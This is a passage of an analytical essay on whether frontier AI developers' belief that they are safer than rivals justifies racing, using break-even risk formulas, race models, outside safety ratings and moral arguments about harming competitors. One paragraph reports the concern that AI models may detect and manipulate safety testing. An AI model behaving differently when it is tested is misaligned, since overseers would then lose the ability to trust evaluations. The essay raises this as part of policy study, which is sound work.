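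Zarkesh thinks the incentive is personal as well as institutional. People who have built their identity around doing good find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and thinking better of their competitors makes that possibility harder to dismiss. Zarkesh reports recognizing the extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving Anthropic and talking to hundreds of people outside it.

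OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses shows how this might work. These figures measure how poorly a model predicts text, so they roughly indicate how advanced it is, and companies guard them closely. Zarkesh sees the disclosure as a conciliatory gesture that could help the companies agree on how to slow down, but concedes that OpenAI may also expect a rule based on this measure to suit it. Both interpretations are reasonable, but a company that justifies its speed by distrusting OpenAI will find the second more convincing. It will also have reasonable objections to any particular rule, because every proposed rule has flaws.

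Zarkesh's testimony has limits too. Someone who has quit a job has a motive to believe that quitting was right, and new acquaintances can create biases as well as correct old ones. Zarkesh also does not want Anthropic to close. The letter concludes that the case for Anthropic's existence no longer needs to rest on a pessimistic view of competitors.

### What Coxon could compare

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned on 7 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but were locked in a race to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

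If Coxon is right, Anthropic's better understanding has not made it behave correspondingly better, and may even have made the race feel more necessary. A company can worry more than its rival and still run the same risks, and only the difference in risk counts in the break-even formula.

Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Nolan. Hubinger also said Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers have methods that nudge AI towards better behaviour but no reliable way to align it. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

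These statements are good evidence against the view that Anthropic's staff are simply deluded about their own company, since people who were flattering themselves would hardly volunteer such figures. But Hubinger and Marks were candid about r, and the case for racing depends on R − r. Someone can be honest about how dangerous their own work is and still overestimate how much worse a competitor would be.

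Amodei's response to the resignation was less candid. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei responded by insisting that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic, an interpretation Coxon rejected almost immediately. So8res is a harsh critic of the company, but the episode fits Zarkesh's argument well, because Coxon had criticised two companies and the head of one took the criticism to be mainly about the other.

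### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even unbiased developers can go wrong as a group if any one of them can act alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When several people independently judge whether an action would be good, and any of them can take it, the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to act.

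Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to start a risky new kind of AI research. The research would make the world more dangerous, but each developer has a 20 percent chance of concluding, by honest mistake, that it would make the world safer. If only one of them could act, the chance that the research goes ahead would be 20 percent. With five, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If all five followed a majority vote, the chance would be about 6 percent.

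The curse also gives a developer a reason to doubt its own judgement. If the research was equally likely to be good or bad to begin with, and each developer judges correctly 80 percent of the time, a developer that thinks it good should be 80 percent confident. If it then learns that the other four have independently judged it bad, its confidence should fall to about 1.5 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conclude that people in this position should act less readily than their own judgement suggests. They can talk to the others, defer to the group, or allow for the fact that whoever wants to act is probably the most optimistic.

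The AI industry differs from the example in two ways. First, frontier developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their mistakes are not independent. At least one of them is therefore less likely to make a mistake, but their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right. Second, several companies have already decided to race, so defenders can fairly say it is too late for one more to start the race by mistake. The curse still applies to every later step that one company can take alone, such as being the first to let AI run its research with little supervision. It also affects who runs AI companies. People who concluded in 2015 or 2021 that founding another lab would be too dangerous did not found one, so the industry's leaders are a poor sample of informed opinion about whether to race.

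### Everyone above average

Ordinary self-flattery adds to the problem. In a 1981 study, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked American and Swedish students to compare their driving with that of others in their group. Among the Americans, 88 percent thought they were safer than the median driver, as did 77 percent of the Swedes. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues pooled 291 samples covering more than 950,000 people and found a strong general tendency for people to rate themselves above average. The effect was larger for personality traits than for abilities.

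People don't overrate themselves at everything. Justin Kruger found in 1999 that they tend to rate themselves below average at things nearly everyone finds hard, such as juggling or computer programming. Aligning a superintelligence is also very hard, so researchers might underrate their own technical skill compared with their rivals'. But a company that claims to be safer is also claiming to be more conscientious and better intentioned, and those resemble the traits people overrate most in themselves. None of these studies tested AI companies, which can check their judgements in ways that a driver can't. The studies are a reason to discount a company's self-assessment, but they don't show by how much.

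### How outsiders rate the companies

Outside comparisons avoid some of these biases. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade the leading companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI and Meta, were all in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that is at least as capable as people. Earlier that year, SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, gave Anthropic 35 percent and OpenAI 33 percent.

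The institute gave Anthropic the highest or joint-highest grade, even though the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, has criticized the company. He told Axios that all the AI labs give in to their incentives, and that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had always talked so much about safety. So Anthropic's belief that it is safer than its rivals has some support from people with no reason to flatter it.

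But these ratings mostly assess policies, published information and visible practices. A company that explains its dangers well will score better than one that keeps quiet, even if their AI is equally dangerous. And no one knows how to convert a grade into a probability of catastrophe. In the example above, the decision depended on whether the edge was three points or four, and a scale on which two companies both get a C+ is far too coarse to show that difference.

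Testing the models is more direct. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Which company looked safer therefore depended on which OpenAI models were compared. These models are now well out of date, and the gap between the two companies' models may have widened since, if CA23's more recent judgement in favour of Anthropic's models is right.

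A model's behaviour today may also be a poor guide to the behaviour of systems that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. If so, a model that recognises tests well could look safer than one that doesn't, and comparisons between companies would become less reliable as the danger grew.

Evaluators who work inside the companies can see more. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, the testing nonprofit, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the methods behind a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. Such a verdict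 helps judge whether a current model is safe to use, but it doesn't estimate the chance of catastrophe if the company builds much more powerful AI first. Still, an organisation with access to both companies is better placed than anyone else to judge how much their precautions differ, and a developer that believes it is safer should want METR to publish a comparison.

The safest company may also not be the least likely to cause a disaster. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That view is compatible with Anthropic's good ratings, because the risk a company adds also depends on how likely it is to build very powerful AI first. If Anthropic has a 50 percent chance of being first and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it is, it adds five percentage points to the total risk.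 A rival with twice the risk of catastrophe but only a 20 percent chance of being first adds four.

### Biased and right

A defender can reply that a motive for holding a belief is no evidence against it. Doctors have a financial interest in believing that medicine works, and it often does. Anthropic's rivals have just as much reason to believe that it is no safer than they are, and people who have resigned have their own motives too. If everybody's motives are suspect, we can only go by the evidence, and what there is from outside the company puts Anthropic at or near the top on safety.

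This is a sound reply to anyone who says Anthropic is wrong to think itself safer. Anthropic probably is safer than most of its competitors. But the argument for racing works only if the edge is large enough, and the evidence about its size is very weak, so bias can easily distort a company's estimate. A company that recognized this would want a wide margin before acting on its own estimate. In the example with a four-point break-even, it might decline to race on an estimated edge of five or six points, and race only if people with no stake in the answer also put the edge well above four.

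A developer would also have to ask which rival it is likely to beat. Outside ratings show a wide gap between Anthropic and companies such as xAI and Meta, but a narrow one between Anthropic and OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are Anthropic's closest competitors at the frontier, so if Anthropic gains a month by racing, it will most likely take first place from one of them. R is then the risk at that company, and a developer that bases R on the most reckless company in the industry will greatly overstate what its speed achieves.

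## What changes when rivals hold roughly the same values?

A developer with little or no safety edge over its nearest rivals can still argue that it would use powerful AI better than they would. The break-even formula leaves out this argument because it counts only the chance of catastrophe and treats all safe outcomes as equally good. A developer that sees a rival's success as a disaster in itself will accept a lot of extra risk to prevent it, while one that would be almost as pleased to see the rival win has little reason to race.

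### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Future of Humanity Institute, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which this difference matters. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability, c, with every value from zero to a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner with s = 0.7 succeeds 70 percent of the time and causes a disaster the other 30 percent.

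A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Every team has the same enmity and the same choices, so no team is safer by nature. Differences in safety come only from how capable the teams are and what they know about each other.

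The effect of enmity (e) is easiest to see when every team knows all the others' capabilities. If the leader has an advantage of Δ over the second team and chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning is therefore worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team gives up trying when the two are equal, which happens at s = Δ/e, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken.

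A leader with an advantage of 0.1 can be only 10 percent safe if its rival's enmity is 1, but 50 percent safe if that enmity is 0.2 and completely safe if it is 0.1 or less. How much safety a lead allows depends on how much the rival minds losing, which developers rarely mention when they explain why they need to be ahead.

When there are n teams and none knows any capabilities, even its own, a team that cuts safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each loss it turns into a win is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε of risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ is at least en. In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, c, and chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger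 risks.

The formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 1, which means that a team can gain as much by dropping every precaution as by having the highest capability instead of the lowest:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 | 5 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |
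| 0.5 | 2 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60 percent | 72 percent | 67 percent |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 percent | 39 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 percent | 40 percent | 22 percent |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If μ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

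A race is least dangerous when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because no team can tell that it is behind. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to reality, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now know much more about both because they test their own models and can use each other's products.

Secrecy is especially dangerous between rivals with similar values. With two teams and an enmity of 0.1, the risk is 39 percent if each team knows only its own capability, but 10 percent if each also knows the other's. If each knows only its own, the risk never falls below a third, however small enmity gets. A more careful team would sometimes lose to a weaker one that took bigger risks, so each has a reason to hurry that has nothing to do with values. The safety argument for racing therefore arises even among teams that want almost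 the same thing. They could mostly avoid this by showing each other how far they had got.

Teams in the model can't make agreements or learn as they go, so it probably understates what similar values could achieve. Its definition of enmity is also broader than a developer making a moral argument should use, since it covers a company that might hate to lose because its rival would run the world badly, or because its rival would get the money.

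Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that these motives can change independently. Under a windfall clause, companies promise to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, which leaves the loser with less to lose without changing anyone's values. If every company pledges half and regards money spent on those causes as no worse than money it wins itself, the enmity that affects their decisions halves. If they regard the donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, it still falls by three-eighths.

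A company can be in a high-enmity race with a rival that shares all its values, because its shareholders would lose out if the rival won. Those losses explain why the company races, but they give nobody else a reason to want it to. A moral argument for racing should count only the enmity that comes from how the world would turn out if the rival won.

### Adding values to the break-even test

The earlier formula can include this values gap. As before, r and R are the developer's and the rival's chances of catastrophe, D is how much racing improves the developer's odds of finishing first, and d is the risk that racing adds whoever wins. Let q be the developer's odds of finishing first if it races. If a safe win by the developer is worth 1, a safe win by the rival 1 − e, and a catastrophe 0, racing is worthwhile only if

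D × [(1 − r) − (1 − R) × (1 − e)] > d × [1 − e × (1 − q)]

The left bracket is how much better the developer's victory would be than the rival's. The right bracket is how much value each point of added risk destroys. It shrinks as e grows because a developer that dislikes its rival's success loses less when a catastrophe prevents that success. With no values gap, the formula reduces to the old one.

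Suppose both developers have a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and racing raises the first one's odds of winning from 25 to 50 percent. The most added risk it should accept is then:

| Values gap (e) | Break-even added risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points |
| 0.05 | 1.2 points |
| 0.2 | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 15 points |
| 1 | 45 points |

In the top row, any added risk is a loss, however much racing improves the developer's odds of winning. In the bottom row, the developer would accept raising the world's chance of catastrophe from 10 to 55 percent in order to win half the time instead of a quarter. For someone who didn't mind which developer won, the only change that mattered would be the 45-point increase in the chance of catastrophe.

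A small values gap can also matter more than a small safety edge. If the rival has the same values but a 12 percent risk of catastrophe, the break-even is half a percentage point. If the rival is just as safe but has slightly worse values, with e at 0.05, the break-even is more than twice as high. Outside auditors can try to compare two companies' precautions, but they can't measure how much worse the future would be under a rival's control. A company that wants to keep racing can therefore respond to good news about a rival's safety by judging the rival's values a little more harshly, and the bias towards mistrusting competitors makes that easy.

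Translating the values gap into a gamble helps check whether the number is reasonable. A developer with a gap of 0.5 should be indifferent between a guarantee that its rival succeeds safely and a coin toss between its own success and catastrophe. At 0.05, it would accept at most a 5 percent chance of catastrophe to replace the rival's safe success with its own. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, even 5 percent is a lot to accept so that one American company is in charge of AI instead of another.

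### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a promise in its 2018 charter based on much the same reasoning. It worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race that left too little time for safety. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

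The two conditions match the two gaps in the formula. If a project is value-aligned, e is close to zero, and if it is as safety-conscious as OpenAI, R is no higher than r. OpenAI would then gain almost nothing by beating it, so any danger that racing added would be a loss. Helping the project does more than dropping out would, because it also gives the leader more people and computing power for safety work. It resembles a merger of rival teams, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend as the most useful way to reduce the number of teams.

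But the clause leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualifies, and a company that wants to keep competing can always find something to dislike about a rival's values. OpenAI's example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, depends on a forecast. If two companies both met that condition, each could wait for the other to stop competing. The clause also covers only the end of the race, and the same charter requires OpenAI to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" until then. By the time OpenAI had to stop, it might already have done much to speed up the race.

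OpenAI used to cite the clause as evidence of its good intentions. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause and the cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI is not known to have come closer to joining forces with a competitor than it did that November. Reuters, citing unnamed people, reported that the directors who had just fired Altman asked Amodei to replace him and raised the idea of merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he declined both proposals. The board made these proposals during a leadership crisis, so they are poor evidence of whether OpenAI would honour the clause in calmer times.

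OpenAI kept the promise, along with the rest of its charter, through its 2025 restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the company's plans. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left the promise out, Euronews (2026) reported. The charter was still on the company's website in June, so OpenAI may have abandoned the promise or merely stopped mentioning it. Because of that uncertainty, the promise can't reassure a rival that is deciding whether to slow down.

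That April, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". His solution was to share the technology broadly so that "no one" would have the ring. If OpenAI could arrange this, it would address the fear that the winner might rule everyone else. But it would also weaken OpenAI's reason for racing, since it matters less who builds AGI first if the winner has to share it. Sharing also wouldn't make up for safety work that companies skipped during the race.

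Anyone who called on OpenAI to honour the clause today would probably name Anthropic as the project to help. Anthropic scores at least as well as OpenAI in outside safety ratings, and Karpf thinks it is winning the race. To refuse, OpenAI would have to argue that Anthropic isn't close to AGI, isn't careful or doesn't share OpenAI's values. If OpenAI pulled ahead, Anthropic would face the same question, but none of its remaining promises about competitors commits it to step aside or help.

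### How alike are the leading developers?

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four competing companies endorsed pacing frontier AI development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published his first pacing essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right", although he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct".

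All four had at some point justified a company by their distrust of someone else in the race or the need to keep up with him. Now they had publicly agreed that AI was improving faster than anyone could make it safe. This is some evidence that they want similar things. At the very least, a developer can no longer justify racing by arguing that its rivals deny the danger.

The agreement was about pace, though, and companies that agree on pace can still differ on what they would do with power, which is what the values gap is about. The four also hadn't settled what pacing meant. Berkowitz doubted that they would agree on what counted as slow and then follow through.

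Political opponents were more suspicious. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the episode would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. His statement made it harder for the company to use the law as an excuse.

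The more general reply is that stated values are weak evidence of what a company will do under pressure. Karpf argues that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money", and that Anthropic would face the same commercial incentives even if Amodei's concern were genuine. ABC News listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been preparing to sell shares to the public, but Altman said OpenAI would put this off for the year because it had too much safety work to do. Such a delay is better evidence than a post on X because it requires some sacrifice, although a company can have several reasons for postponing a share sale.

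This reply gives a developer less reason to trust its rivals' values, but also less reason to trust its own. If money and competition push all the companies towards the same behaviour, the result would probably be much the same whichever one succeeded, and e would be small even if their leaders' private values differed a great deal. A developer that discounts its rivals' promises because of commercial pressure has to discount its own for the same reason. It can, however, point to times when it behaved differently under that pressure.

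Anthropic clashed with the American defence department over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and OpenAI quickly made its own deal afterwards. A would-be dictator would want AI for surveillance and automated force, so this difference gives Anthropic a reason to set e above zero for OpenAI. But one contract is weak evidence that a safe success by OpenAI would be even a fifth as bad as a catastrophe, let alone half as bad.

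A developer gets a number like that only if it believes its rival's success could end in something close to permanent tyranny. Sutskever feared this about Musk in 2017, and Musk feared it about Hassabis. If that is the worry, rules that stop any company from taking power would help more than speed, because they would shrink the values gap no matter who won. Ordinary disagreements about prices, products or which state laws to support can't make e large, because a world where the rival got its way on all of them would still be good.

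Similar values take away the justification for racing. If two companies are about equally safe and want about the same future, each would do better, by its own standards, to let the other win than to make a catastrophe noticeably more likely. They could still race for money, or because each wrongly believed that the other would never stop.

### When the rival is an authoritarian state

Developers most often claim a large values gap when they talk about China. In 2024 Amodei wrote that democracies had to be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, because "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate" (quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*). Anthropic says such a regime might last because AI could replace the people dictators have always needed to watch and repress others. Depending on those people limits how far dictators can go.

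In his September essay, Amodei claimed that American AI companies are safer than projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party and have different values. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that the party's projects would run the alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

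This argument depends almost entirely on the values gap. Suppose e is 0.9 and the other numbers from the last table stay the same, so that both sides have a 10 percent risk and racing raises the democracies' odds of winning from 25 to 50 percent. The democracies should then accept up to 37 points of added risk. Raising the Chinese project's risk of catastrophe from 10 to 30 percent increases that figure by only one point, because the democracies already place little value on that project's success.

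Even people who accept the argument should worry about a number as large as 37 points. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that reasoning similar to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" because falling behind seemed unacceptable. If several powers reason this way, each adds its own risk to the total.

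The main objection is that losing control of AI harms everyone, whoever wins. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might use superintelligence to reach the top of the international order, but if the AI escapes control, it will be at the top instead. The values gap matters only if the winner's AI does what the winner wants, so the more dangerous AI is, the less a values gap can justify. With e still at 0.9, the break-even falls from 37 points to 20 if both sides have a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and to 4 if both have a 90 percent risk.

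Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. This is a little unfair, because Amodei covers both possibilities, and it is consistent to fear both that China might lose control of its AI and that it might keep control. But both can't happen with the same AI, so anyone who thinks that most attempts to build superintelligence would end in loss of control has to give less weight to what the Communist Party would do with an AI that obeyed it.

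Bauschard's other questions are harder to answer. He asks what China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, before it could dominate anyone. A better model isn't enough to produce drones, which also need minerals, factories and trained engineers. He also cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI. In the formula, that danger belongs in d, along with the risks of hasty engineering.

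The value of an American victory is uncertain too. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. The more likely that is, the smaller the difference in value between an American victory and a Chinese one. They also doubt that China is racing, citing Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They observe that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China, which is odd if it believes it is in a race for survival. If China isn't racing, American companies can slow down a good deal before D becomes large. But they can't slow down indefinitely, because China could eventually overtake them even without racing.

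Amodei draws roughly that conclusion himself. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of authoritarian states, above all China. His argument from China therefore limits how much the democracies can slow down together, but gives them no reason to hurry within that limit. It does even less to justify one American company trying to beat another. If Anthropic gains a month on OpenAI and China's chances stay the same, the relevant difference in values is between Anthropic and OpenAI.

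Chinese developers can make the same argument about American ones. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that other companies would develop their models even if he slacked off, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He thought advanced AI should be cheap and open to everyone, and didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so. He wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but reports that comments in China's online tech communities were overwhelmingly supportive.

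Liu is one employee, and DeepSeek hasn't endorsed his post. But his reasoning contains nearly every premise of the American argument, including the claim to have better intentions. A defender of Amodei can reply that the two positions aren't equally good, because a one-party state that jails its critics is worse than a flawed democracy. That may well be right, and it could justify a high e on the American side, but it won't lower the e on the Chinese side, and the danger of the race depends on both.

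Enmity also depends on what each side does. Amodei's essay asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) reports that he believed such measures, done well, would widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. The same essay proposed cooperating with China on pacing. Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted an expert who called the two proposals contradictory. Zhang writes that Chinese technologists who once felt they shared their American counterparts' aims are starting to see them as driven by anti-Chinese ideology.

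Amodei is betting that export controls will increase the leader's lead (Δ) by a larger proportion than they increase its rival's enmity (e). Because the formula for the leader's safety is Δ/e, the controls give it more room for precautions only if he is right. If Beijing already regards an American victory as almost as bad as a catastrophe, its enmity can't rise much further and the controls are probably worth it. If its enmity is still moderate, a policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the leader no safer.

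## Does a safety edge excuse harsh conduct towards rivals?

Governments use export controls to hold rivals back, and companies can do it by refusing to sell to each other, hiring away each other's staff, running hostile advertisements and lobbying for laws that suit them. A developer that defends such conduct on safety grounds assumes that someone worse would win if it held back. Philosophers were already debating that excuse in the 1970s, in relation to work on chemical and biological weapons.

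### "If I don't, someone worse will"

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams published a critique of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever has the best consequences. He imagined George, a chemist with small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague offers him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague answers that the research will go on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

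A utilitarian would tell George to accept, because his family would gain and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this left out the idea that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do". If George must drop his deepest commitments whenever somebody else is ready to do worse, then other people's plans determine how he lives. But Williams didn't think this settled every case. In a companion example, a traveller, Jim, can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought he probably should.

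George's position is closest to that of a researcher deciding whether to join a frontier company, and it supports the company itself less than it seems to. George fills an existing vacancy, whereas the founders of a new AI company create one, and extra competitors can make everyone hurry. George also does good only by working more slowly than the other man would. If he took the job and then tried to outpace him, most of the utilitarian case for taking it would disappear. So the example may support a careful developer's presence at the frontier, but it is hard to use in defence of racing.

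Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, examined the excuse in his 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" and was more sympathetic to it than Williams was. If somebody else really would do the same thing, and refusing has no other effects, then refusing only keeps the refuser's own hands clean, and Glover didn't think that was worth much when other people suffer for it. But he insisted on counting side effects, such as the example a refusal sets.

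Glover also attacked a related excuse, that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has plainly harmed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could notice losing a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover answered that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

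Under Glover's approach, an AI developer's excuse is a factual claim that needs evidence. The developer has to show that its replacement would behave at least as badly and that its own refusal would influence nobody. It also can't count its own contribution to the haste as zero just because four other companies are rushing too, since if the five together add ten points of risk, somebody is responsible for those points.

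Neither philosopher's example involves hurting the other candidate. Suppose George gets the job by spreading a damaging rumour about the zealous chemist. He would then have to argue that the rumour was a lesser evil, because he has done more than take a job someone else would have taken.

### Tests for a lesser evil

The break-even formula supports a respectable argument for hindering a rival. A developer that speeds up improves its odds of winning but adds danger through haste. If it slows its rival instead, it can improve its odds without hurrying. With a safety edge of only two percentage points, a 25-point gain in its chance of finishing first would then lower the total risk by half a point, with no added risk from haste to offset the reduction.

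Harsh conduct towards a rival usually has drawbacks that count against any safety benefit. The rival may retaliate, or stop trusting the developer enough to agree on a joint slowdown. A good result on average also doesn't by itself make it permissible to harm someone. Under both just-war theory and the legal defence of necessity, the justification for a harm depends on whether something milder would have worked, whether the harm was proportionate to the evil it prevented, whether the person had tried the alternatives, and whether it was likely to succeed. The size of a safety edge mainly affects the judgement about proportion. A developer could be far safer than its rival and still act wrongly by sabotaging a project that would have slowed down if asked.

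Another test is whether the developer could accept every rival reasoning the same way. Several companies have believed they were the safer one, so a rule that lets safer developers harm less safe ones would in practice let all of them harm each other. Limiting the rule to developers that really are safer would lead to the same conduct, because each developer would still have to act on its own belief about who is safer.

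Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams before resigning, applies this kind of test in his proposed principles for the race, asking which rules would be good for everyone in a similar situation to adopt. He defines racing as doing something that would be bad for others and justifying it by saying that it improves the developer's chance of winning and that the developer's victory would be better for the world. Under this definition, harming a rival for the sake of safety is racing, even if it makes nobody go faster.

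His principles require anyone who imposes serious risks on others to have overwhelming evidence of net benefit, reviewed by independent people. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms don't justify the risk, but benefits ten times as large might. Under the tenfold standard, a developer whose racing adds one point of risk and raises its odds of winning by 25 points would need a safety edge of 40 points, rather than the four needed to break even. Racers should also write down in advance when they would stop, keep checking how close their rivals are, and seriously try negotiation even if they expect it to fail, since trying does little harm compared with racing.

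Saunders's main example of people who didn't stop is the Manhattan Project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined to keep Hitler from having the only atomic bomb, and resigned once it was clear that Germany wouldn't build one. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, though the original reason for the work was gone. Some of the project's scientists signed a petition asking that Japan get a chance to surrender on stated terms before the bomb was used, but it never reached President Truman. The scientists had weighed the danger of a rival winning, and then lost all say over how their own side used the weapon.

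Saunders lists sabotage among the alternatives to an arms race. He points to the wartime operations in occupied Norway against the production of heavy water that Germany could have used, and to the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme, which he says cost much less than the Iraq war. But he wouldn't condone sabotage of AI projects today, or by anyone except a government. On his view, no safety edge would justify a leading company hacking its rivals, which the AI 2040 roadmap suggests one might do.

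Most of what AI companies do to each other is much milder. One way to sort this conduct is to set aside the safety claim and ask whether the same act would be acceptable from a company that sold accounting software. If so, it is ordinary competition and needs no excuse. Otherwise, the safety claim alone has to justify it.

### Cutting rivals off

In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes coding software. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power. Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. It told WIRED that OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tools, in breach of terms that forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. OpenAI replied that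 testing other companies' models was standard practice and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

A company that sells accounting software could do all of this. OpenAI's own terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI run benchmarks and safety tests on Claude. That exception matters for safety because, without it, Anthropic would have made it harder for the two companies to find faults in each other's models.

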